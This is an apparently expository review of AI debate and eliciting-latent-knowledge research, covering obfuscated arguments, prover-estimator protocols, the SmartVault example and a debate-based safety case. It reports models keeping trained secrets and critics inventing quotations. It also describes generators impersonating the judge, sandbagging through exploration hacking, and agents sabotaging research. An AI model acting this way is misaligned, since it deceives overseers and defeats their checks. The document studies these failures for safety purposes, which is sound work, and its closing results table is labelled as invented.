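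Finding such probabilities may still be very hard. The proof bounds Bob's computation by a fixed multiple of Alice's, but that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists without giving a practical way to find it. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one.

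In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The definition now limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability, rather than in its probability given the other subclaims.

### Searching at random for a flaw

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same kind of argument with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too fragile, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

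Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 papers support some conclusion, and says that 66 of them do. If there is really no majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he therefore has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. With three levels of such claims, he has at least a 1/64 chance of catching her in a single debate. Over about 300 debates, he has a 99% chance of catching her at least once, even though the full argument could contain 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

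Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he does not need to know which paper Alice has misreported. If the conclusion of a sufficiently stable argument is wrong, many of its steps must be wrong too, so stability replaces the knowledge of the flaw that Bob relied on in the original game. In this protocol, each honest debater does best by following the rules on every question, whatever its opponent does, whereas in prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

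Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than random checking against an obfuscated argument if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn how a human would judge something is to ask. Finding a flaw then takes about ρ^*d* judgements. For the argument with 1,024 statements, ρ is 2 and *d* is 10, so a method that decides correctly at least 90% of the time may need at least 820 judgements, including any that Bob looks up himself. To do much better, a debater would need some other way of knowing where to look. Li and colleagues ask whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might provide one, but leave the question open.

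### Whether honest arguments can still win

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced their protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on a forum for AI safety research, where Beth Barnes replied. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. She argued that judges could always have protected themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty had always been completeness, meaning that honest arguments must also be able to win. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post, and she found the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a little misleading.

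Each of the honest physics arguments contained many claims, and an error in any one of them could have undermined the conclusion. Bob can defeat such an argument by doubting every claim a little, even when all of them are true. The protocol of Li and colleagues has the same limitation, because Alice loses as soon as Bob shows that her argument is too fragile.

Irving agreed with Barnes. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to contain obfuscated arguments, and thought that most experiments since the original ones had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, gave the result more weight because he suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that they affected only completeness. The July 2026 version of the paper keeps its title but claims only to mitigate obfuscation,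 and acknowledges that the protocol cannot judge certain problems accurately even when both debaters know the answer.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. The first is that it may be rare, either because her recipe for obfuscated arguments does not work for every claim or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought counterexamples to that last idea were easy to find, but also that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

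Suppose an honest debater in the bridge example has a simulation, a scale-model test and the records of similar bridges. If the conclusion needs all three to be right, ρ is 3. If any two are enough, ρ falls to 1.5, because at least two would have to be wrong together. But a debater can lower ρ this way only if it has independent evidence, and a long mathematical proof may offer none.

The other possibility is a protocol that detects when the debaters would be able to locate a flaw in an argument if it had one. Experts who understand primality tests can quickly tell whether a step in a proof about them is sound, so their failure to find a flaw is evidence that the proof is sound. Nobody has a comparable understanding of where the factors of RSA-2048 lie. Neither prover-estimator debate nor its successor distinguishes between these two cases.

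Pfau suggested using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often debaters can find stable arguments. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so the judge could not settle the question by checking the logic. The honest debater would have to explain why one proof was more natural than another, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

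### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models as prover and estimator, using reading-comprehension questions about passages several thousand words long. Both started as copies of the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and more powerful models stood in for the human judge. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

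Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. The researchers updated the estimator every round to reduce the squared error of its probabilities, treating the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims as correct. They updated the prover every fifth round, rewarding it for finding subclaims on which the estimator was badly wrong and for breakdowns that led to correct answers.

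Neither model learned much. The estimator's errors fluctuated but didn't steadily improve, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

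Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn, through ordinary training, to follow incentives that work at equilibrium. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but their experiment cannot separate the two. All the models were small, the debates were shallow, and 100 rounds allowed only about 20 updates of the prover. Guan and Hou themselves list limited computing power and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. They also describe two simpler baselines, a single model and an ordinary debate, but report no results for them, so we cannot tell whether these models would have learned better without the prover-estimator rules.

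Guan and Hou also trained on a different game from the one in the theory. Their estimator learned from labels for individual subclaims, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol for subclaims that people may be unable to label. In the theory, the estimator is an opponent whose payoff is the negative of the prover's, and nobody has to trust it. Guan and Hou describe their estimator as a trusted agent and reward it only for accuracy.

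The experiment did not test obfuscation. The arguments contained no deliberately hidden flaws, and the researchers did not measure whether the prover tried to hide any. They recommend getting reliable verdicts, coherent subclaims and a well-calibrated estimator before testing the models on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

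## How debate relates to eliciting latent knowledge

A debater who cannot find the flaw in an argument can still tell the judge that there is one. A model may also know things that never come up in a debate, because neither side would gain by mentioning them. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the overseer cannot check the report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had helped to invent AI debate, but he and his co-authors concluded that it would not solve ELK.

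### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

The main example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system, the SmartVault, operates the vault's many devices in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow. Its main component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

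Some actions lead to good footage without protecting the diamond. A plan might let a thief put a screen in front of the camera, or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to take the screen into account, so in some sense it has the information that the camera no longer shows the room. But it outputs only footage, so the owner never finds out. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently clever plan might produce good footage on all of them.

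Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is an honest "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

The obvious way to train a reporter is on scenes simple enough for people to know what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would do well on these scenes. The direct translator translates the predictor's internal information about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. They agree on simple scenes, but if a plan hides a theft from people watching the footage, the translator reports the theft while the simulator reports that all is well.

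If people label 10,000 simple scenes correctly, the simulator and the translator both score 100%. If people mislabel 50 of them, the translator scores 99.5%, while the simulator still scores 100% because it reproduces the mistakes. Training might produce the translator anyway, which Christiano and colleagues find plausible at first sight. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They count a failure as clear only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that it is wrong.

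### What a better-informed judge would still miss

Debate could improve the training labels by helping people understand the vault. They could then label harder scenes, which a reporter that simulated an unaided viewer would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider using debate or similar methods to train AI assistants that give people this help. They conclude that ELK would remain unsolved even if the training worked as well as anyone could hope, so that the assistants honestly described whatever they discovered.

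Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, may learn more efficiently than science. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the model's predictions. People and their assistants learn by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and considering arguments, and they adopt only changes they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge equally efficiently. Christiano and colleagues use the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train.

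Suppose a plan exploits an obscure property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The predictor has learned the effect from data, but the assistants have not discovered it. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people available will then report the diamond as safe.

The counterexample depends on how many resources are allowed, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that uses only slightly more than training the predictor alone. They also concede that someone might undermine the counterexample by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

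The informed-advocate assumption fails here because only the predictor has the relevant information, and it is not in the debate. The assistants all lack the same fact, so no reward scheme would elicit it from them.

### Two ways of knowing

One remedy would be to have two copies of the predictor debate each other. Both debaters would then know about the transistors. There is still an argument that debate would leave ELK unsolved, and it has three premises:

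1. Debate rewards a debater only for persuading the judge.
2. Some of what a model knows comes from training on many examples, and the model has no series of steps to show for it.
3. A debater cannot persuade the judge with knowledge it cannot show.

It follows that such knowledge earns a debater nothing, so debate gives a model no reason to report it.

If the argument is right, debate falls short of what some of its developers wanted from it. Barnes and Christiano describe their ultimate goal as a mechanism for learning anything a model knows. Whenever a model can efficiently find the right answer to a question, the mechanism should favour that answer without needing too many human judgements. If a model recommends a plan because of the plan's expected consequences, they wanted it to tell people what those consequences are.

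The second premise comes from their working hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things: step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation, and learning and generalising from data. Debate is designed to verify the first kind of knowledge. Barnes and Christiano thought that much of what a model knows might still have a long supporting argument whose steps people could follow, even if the model had learned it another way.

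Human experts make the hypothesis plausible. An engineer who has inspected 2,000 bridges may look at one and be justifiably 90% sure that it is unsafe. She may still be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step and that would make the layperson equally sure. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often in this position, because experts use concepts that laypeople lack and have learned from experience to trust them. How much of a language model's knowledge is like this is still an open empirical question.

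The third premise is too strong, because a debater with no evidence to show can still win if the judge already agrees with it. Suppose two copies of the predictor debate whether the diamond is in the vault, and each chooses its own answer. Both know that the diamond is gone. Let *q* be the probability that the judge sides with a debater who says "gone" against one who says "there". If both give the same answer, each wins half the time.

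| Chance of winning | Opponent says "there" | Opponent says "gone" |
|---|---|---|
| Debater says "there" | 1/2 | 1 − *q* |
| Debater says "gone" | *q* | 1/2 |

Whatever the opponent says, a debater does better to answer "gone" when *q* is above one half and "there" when it is below. If a clock in the footage keeps jumping back ten seconds, either debater can point this out, and *q* might be 90%. Both debaters then say "gone", and the owner learns the truth. If the thief used the transistor trick and left no trace on film, *q* might be 5%, and both debaters say "there".

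When the judge already leans towards the right answer, debate does reward a debater for knowledge it cannot demonstrate, but this is also when she needs that knowledge least. A model trained by debate might also report such knowledge out of a general habit of honesty, but debate would not have given it an incentive to.

### An opponent with the same weights

One reply is that an opponent with the same weights knows whatever the first debater knows, so neither copy has secret knowledge that would let it lie without the other noticing. This helps when the judge can follow the relevant evidence, because either copy can produce it. But in the transistor case, both copies know the truth, and the second has no better way than the first to convince the judge.

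Assigning sides would force one copy to say "gone". But that copy would also say "gone" when the diamond was safe, so the judge would learn nothing from the claim alone.

A similar problem limits one of Christiano and colleagues' practical suggestions. If they had to deal with a powerful AI system at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They warn that this stops working once training rewards any reporter for saying alarming things, and a debater assigned to argue "gone" gets that kind of reward.

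The copy assigned to say "gone" may still argue better when it is right, as the central claim of AI debate predicts. But in the transistor case, the judge would have to be able to follow what made its argument better.

### Reading the opponent's activations

Another reply is that a debater who can see its opponent's activations, as Irving and colleagues suggested, should easily discover deliberate lies, even if it cannot always refute them. Discovering the lie does not help in the transistor case. A debater that is a copy of its opponent learns nothing new from the opponent's activations, and if both have answered "there", exposing the opponent's lie would also expose its own.

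Suppose one copy does say "gone" and shows the judge its opponent's activations. If the judge can inspect the network directly, the activations are hard evidence, because the debater cannot fake them. But the judge still cannot verify the debater's claims about what they mean. The debater may say that a certain neuron is active only when the diamond is missing, and the judge has no obvious way to tell whether this is true.

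Christiano and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in connection with interpretability, the study of how models work internally. If a single neuron represented the model's belief about the diamond, people could read that neuron, but they would still have to make sure it did not represent what a person would believe about the diamond. The problem is harder when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's activations, perhaps one more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter could then essentially invent the structure people were looking for, and presumably so could a debater.

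### Testing a claim by its consequences

The strongest reply is that a debater might not need to explain how it knows something if it can make predictions that the judge can check. The engineer may be unable to say why the bridge looks unsafe, but she can predict that a gauge on one pier will show unusual movement when the next lorry crosses. If she keeps being right where her opponent is wrong, the judge has good reason to trust her knowledge even though she cannot put it into an argument.

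However, it works only when the competing answers predict different observations. Both answers about the diamond fit the same footage. Somebody could visit the vault, but the owner needs the answer before she approves the plan, and the thief might have the diamond by the time anyone gets there. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, AI systems incapacitate human inspectors and write their reports for them.

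The debaters could instead build a record on questions that people can check. This has the same weakness as training a reporter on simple scenes. Whenever well-informed people are right, a debater who says what they would believe has the same record as one who tells the truth.

Harder test cases would reduce the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the viewers. The operator knows what really happened, so they can supply the correct label. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would fail such a test, but another could pass by simulating a viewer who looks for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would still miss the transistors, because no human operator would have thought of them.

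The judge could also test whether a debater's claims are consistent. Barnes and Christiano developed a rule called cross-examination, which saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which does not know where the debate went next. A liar therefore has to settle the details of its story in advance or risk contradicting itself. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

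Christiano and colleagues mention the related result that two cooperating provers who cannot communicate are much more powerful than two competing ones. Neither prover knows what the other has been asked, so their answers will match only if they have a story that stays consistent whatever the questions are.

They also propose consistency checks for reporters. A human simulator might report tampering in a scene where it is obvious and deny it in an almost identical scene where it is hidden. People could catch this by comparing many scenes, but a reporter could learn to give whatever answers looked consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, although they describe their argument as far from watertight. At least for a single scene, a reporter can easily tell a consistent false story by saying that the diamond is where the camera shows it.

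### A second model as a probe

Young is more optimistic and calls debate a protocol for ELK, because competing against an opponent with independent knowledge can force a model to reveal what it knows. That opponent acts as the "probe", a role that usually belongs to an interpretability tool. According to Young, the private information value, η, measures exactly how much latent knowledge debate can elicit this way.

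But η measures what one model knows that the other doesn't, while ELK is about what a single model knows but doesn't report. Two copies of the same model have an η of zero no matter how much they both fail to report, so Young's formula predicts no gain from debate in the transistor case.

The claim also depends on the perfect judge in Young's model. A single model would get its best score from such a judge by giving its best answer, including anything relevant it knew about transistors. ELK is difficult because the overseer cannot recognise the right answer.

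Part of the analysis assumes that the models reveal what they know. In one version, one model learns from the other in each round of debate. If the second model always reveals its most useful remaining knowledge, the first learns everything relevant in at most *m* rounds, where *m* is the number of separate directions in which their knowledge differs. If the second model reveals only a fraction γ of what it could in each round, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to *m*/γ. If γ is zero, the first model learns nothing. The proof takes γ as given, so it shows how withholding slows the transfer of knowledge but does not show that competition prevents withholding.

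A second model can still provide useful evidence. For example, one trained on the vault's electrical records might detect odd behavior in the camera's memory, which would help the owner even if the owner learned nothing from the predictor.

### What the 2025 safety case assumes

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might rely on debate. A safety case gives the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a given way. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developer would train the agent with prover-estimator debate and continue training it during use. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

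The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. Christiano and colleagues instead require that a model not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. A model that has never learned about the transistors and wrongly says that the diamond is safe meets their standard but not the sketch's. A human simulator meets the sketch's standard whenever people are right. Under the sketch's definition, the developer does not have to establish what the debaters know, but does have to show that their answers are usually correct.

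Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, *M*, which would work through every possible argument and counterargument and ask a real or simulated human to judge the end of each line of argument. The safety case depends on debate giving nearly the same answers as *M*, and on *M*'s answers being mostly true.

Latent knowledge causes two problems for this plan. A model may have learned something as a rule of thumb, and turning it into a deductive argument might take an enormous tree of claims, which could make it impractical to train debaters to play the game well. Other truths may have no suitable argument. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially plausible in AI research, where it may be hard to defend a researcher's taste by deduction. They expect it to reduce the range of questions that debate can answer.

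In the transistor case, the result could be worse than no answer. If no argument that a person can judge leads to the transistors, every line of argument that *M* examines will support the footage. *M* will then give a confident answer that the diamond is safe, and debaters trained to match *M* will give the same answer.

The sketch also addresses exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn high reward, so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument because it does not want people to learn the argument. The safety case requires evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward in this way. One idea is to train the estimator further while keeping the prover fixed. If the prover's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking.

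Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get reliable evidence of this kind, and they strongly expect it to require new methods for looking inside the model. Even reliable evidence would cover only knowledge that a debater loses reward by withholding. A debater loses no reward by keeping quiet about the transistors, so one that did so would still pass the test.

The sketch's remaining protection limits the damage from mistakes. The agent works in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after each run, and the safety case assumes that every mistake does as much harm as possible. An unacceptable outcome must therefore require more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows in one run. This protects against occasional mistakes, whatever their cause. It would help less if human judges consistently missed one kind of fact, because the error rate could then be much higher than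 the developers believed.

In an online discussion, Irving, a co-author of the sketch, wrote that his group had deliberately assumed for years that the two debaters have similar heuristics and computing power. This assumption rules out one debater winning only because it has better heuristics. But a judge who does not share those heuristics may still be unable to recognise a truth that both debaters can see.

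### Using debate and ELK together

A solution to ELK would make debate much more powerful. If people could trust a model's reports, debaters could cite those reports as hard evidence. Christiano and colleagues imagine two AI systems debating which of two people should be in charge of a decision. Each debater would support its predictions by questioning a model that honestly reported what it knew. The debaters would still have to argue about which facts mattered, but would no longer have to prove everything from steps the judge could check.

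Debate could also help with ELK. Christiano and colleagues would push debate and similar methods as far as possible to improve human understanding if they faced a powerful AI system and had little time to prepare. They think that combining this with deliberately tricky scenes may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. Their counterexample shows that debate can fail in the worst case, but it could still work in many ordinary cases.

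They also describe a hope, common among alignment optimists, that developers can avoid the hardest version of ELK for now. Developers would train only weaker systems, using debate or similar methods to break tasks into pieces that people can understand, and those systems would help find a lasting solution. The 2025 sketch resembles this plan because it covers a slightly superhuman system whose work would include alignment research. How well the plan works will depend partly on how much such a system knows that it cannot show people and has no reason to mention.

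## Whether competition brings out knowledge that models do not state

Researchers can now measure some of what a language model knows but leaves out of its answers. The measurements cover three kinds of unspoken knowledge:

- answers that a model recognises as right but rarely or never produces;
- facts that a probe can read although the model's output omits them (a probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations);
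- information that shapes a model's behaviour without the model putting it into words.

An opponent could help with each of these only under certain conditions, and much of the evidence so far comes from models working without one.

### Right answers that a model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model, had another model mark them, and added the true answer if it was missing. They then scored every candidate answer in several ways, including how likely the model was to produce it, how likely the model was to call it true when asked, and a probe's estimate of how likely it was to be right.

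They define a model's knowledge of a fact, under a given way of scoring, as

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Chance of producing it | Chance of calling it true | Probe's score |
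|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model almost never generates "Volvo Buses". It readily accepts that answer when it is proposed, but it accepts the wrong answer "BMW Group" just as readily. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, and its score for the best answer is still below one half. Ranking the answers perfectly therefore requires less than what people usually mean by knowing something.

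For all three models and all four types of question, asking a model to check answers revealed more knowledge than looking at what it was likely to produce, and the probe revealed more still. On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than the best score from the model's outputs (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

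The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions, so it did not memorise the answers. But it was trained to tell right answers from wrong ones on this kind of question, and the models had no equivalent training. Ordinary training of the models on the same examples might close some of the gap without any opponent.

### Secrets that models learn to keep

The models in that study had no incentive to hide anything, but in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets. One gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing the instruction. A third answered questions as though it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret, much as a weak judge has to oversee stronger debaters.

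The most effective methods were to write the beginning of a model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, or to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. Neither needed access to the model's activations. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender, although random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The secret word was harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

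Reading the activations also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse a direct question about its secret without representing the secret in its activations, so there may be nothing to read at that moment. These methods looked much better in an earlier draft of the study because narrow training had left traces of the secret throughout the models' activations. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. Their previous paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), had found both kinds of method effective on a simpler secret-word model.

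These results are less encouraging for debate than they look, because an opponent can question a debater but normally cannot write the beginning of its replies. The opponent's questions would be more like the direct requests that these models had learned to refuse. A debate designer could let opponents write the beginning of each other's replies, but this technique also works without a debate. Cywiński and colleagues also warn that secrets that emerge over long training may be harder to extract than ones implanted in a single step.

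### What a model is able to report

A model may be unable to report some information even when it is using that information and has no reason to hide it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, studied this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, which they call the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's activations for each word in its vocabulary. On average, that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later.

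In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the model's internal representation of a different item into a few word directions, which accounted for 6 or 7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping in the word directions alone put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. A probe can use the whole representation, but the model's own reports seem to depend almost entirely on the word directions.

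Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to human awareness. People can describe an image that comes to mind, but not the brain processes that adjust their posture.

A test with line lengths shows that a question can change what a model is able to report. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke lines in about the right place, but the lens found no numbers in the passage. Changing the model's internal counts from the forties to the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the lens found number words at 20 positions in the passage, and the model answered 46. The same change to its internal counts made it answer 65. The model was already using the length to break lines, but apparently put it into a reportable form only when asked.

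A model can fail to state information that it is able to report. The researchers wrote the start of some replies so that the model chose an option it had previously rejected, for example in a choice between animal welfare and cheaper food. The word "BUT" became prominent inside the model, yet the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. When the reply began with a factual error or a plainly wrong account of someone else's preferences, the model argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. A debater assigned to a side it does not favour might also have objections that it never voices.

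The lens can show only concepts that correspond to single words or parts of words in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense. Even when it shows nothing, the model may still be able to report the information in some other way. The researchers therefore recommend it as one tool for checking models and do not claim that it would reveal every harmful plan.

### Detecting a flaw and stating it

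Debate needs models that can turn the flaws they detect into criticism a judge can use. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to measure this ability in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models at OpenAI to summarise some aspect of a text, classify whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique describing the flaw. Each model learned all these tasks together, so it should be able to draw on the same knowledge when critiquing as when summarising.

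The researchers then compared how well a model could generate answers, discriminate good ones from bad, and critique them. Suppose a model correctly flags 80 of 100 flawed summaries but can describe a real flaw in only 60. In the other 20 it flags, it seems to detect something it does not state. If models learned to explain more of what they detect as they grew, this gap between discriminating and critiquing should shrink.

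Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' ability to critique answers catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into a critique.

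Unspoken reasons may not explain the whole gap. A model might flag a summary because it deals with a difficult passage, without having noticed any particular error. Gekhman and colleagues similarly note that a model can tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. The 2022 critics also learned by imitating critiques written by people and were not rewarded for convincing a judge, so competition might have taught them to explain more.

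More recent work has tried giving critics that reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a Gemini model to play both a generator, which solves mathematics problems, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model acted as judge and did not change during training. The main experiment used no answer key for training, but a side experiment used one to find out what the critic was capable of learning:

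- When the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately.
- When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly.

This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found, although the model here was much stronger and had a direct incentive to close it. But the cause may be different. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy, in which case the critic may have explained errors well enough without getting credit for it.

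In the main experiment, critics learned to win, which only partly meant revealing what they knew. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, but later they rarely did, even when their instructions told them to confirm correct solutions. Some of their objections identified steps the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the question. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length.

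The same paper describes two other recent studies with mixed results. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training in debate made generators more accurate, but that critics exploited the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the most successful of several attempts instead of training the debaters. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic brought little further improvement.

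### Three ways an opponent might help

An opponent could help a model state more of what it knows by cueing its memory, making a longer search worthwhile, or teaching it to put its knowledge into words.

The line-length test suggests that the right question can bring information into a form the model can report. The Volvo example shows that a model may also recognise an answer it would never have produced, so if one debater says "Volvo Buses", the other may realise that this is right.

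But the right answer can act as a cue only after someone states it. Suppose each statement a debater makes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the right answer. Two copies of the model making ten statements each would then have about a 2% chance of mentioning it. An opponent with different knowledge might do better, but so might a fixed list of questions, which would need no opponent. And if the cue reminds a debater of a fact that damages its own case, that debater still has a reason not to mention it. The cue then helps only if the opponent also remembers the fact and can use it.

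A model working alone may stop at the first answer that satisfies the judge. An opponent who might find a flaw makes a longer search worthwhile. The Gemini experiment provides some evidence for this. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost all its solutions. With a critic, this behaviour did not appear late in training, presumably because it was no longer rewarded.

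More searching can find only answers that the model is able to produce. In the study of factual questions, the models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose the best of 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the true answer to the candidates whenever the model had failed to produce it raised accuracy to 32.0%. Most of the possible gain therefore came from supplying answers that 1,000 samples had missed.

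Training can also stop rewarding models for searching further. In the Gemini experiment, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the generator after about 40%. Once a critic has found a reliable way to impress the judge, training gives it little incentive to look for deeper errors.

Repeated debates might train a model to explain things it could previously only detect. The Anthropic researchers found that training a model to say something in one situation can change how it behaves in another. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on its principles whenever somebody interrupted a task and asked for one. They then tested it, without interruptions, in situations where an AI agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means fully dishonest. When they suppressed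 the word directions linked to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

In that experiment, however, the researchers designed the training to favour good reflections. In debate, the judge's verdict determines what the model learns. The Gemini judge voted eight times on each solution, and each debater's reward was mainly the share of votes it won. If a true but subtle objection would win three votes and a confident bluff would win five, the critic gets 0.375 for the objection and 0.625 for the bluff, so training makes bluffs more common.

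As the transistor case showed, debate does not reward knowledge that the judge cannot recognise, and none of these mechanisms removes that limit. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a worse possibility, in which debaters become so much more capable than the judge that training reinforces sophisticated errors she finds plausible. However, the Haiku experiment makes it conceivable that a habit of explaining would spread to questions the judge does not understand.

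Replacing the judge with an answer key can avoid this problem. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a single model both to solve problems alone and to weigh conflicting answers in private. Correct final answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, and the method uses only problems on which the model's attempts disagree. This can reward knowledge that no judge would have recognised, but it requires questions with known answers, as does scoring debaters against outcomes.

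### An experiment that would decide it

To find out whether competition brings out unspoken knowledge, researchers could measure the gap between probed and stated knowledge before and after debate training. They would have to compare the change with what happens when the same model gets an equal amount of training alone. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers and keep the answers out of training. Separate those on which the judge accepts the right answer once somebody explains it from those on which she does not.
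2. Measure how often a probe identifies the right answer and how often the model states it when asked directly.
3. Train one copy of the model through debate and another alone, with the same judge, questions and computing budget.
4. Fit a new probe to each trained model, since training may have changed its activations, and repeat both measurements on questions that neither the models nor the probes have seen.

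It would be a mistake to look only at the gap, as these invented results show.

| | Probe identifies the answer | Model states the answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After debate training | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| After training alone | 60% | 47% | 13 points |
| After training that makes the model forget | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

Debate and forgetting both halve the gap, but only debate increases how much of its knowledge the model states. Training alone accounts for seven of the ten points gained by debate, so competition accounts for the other three.

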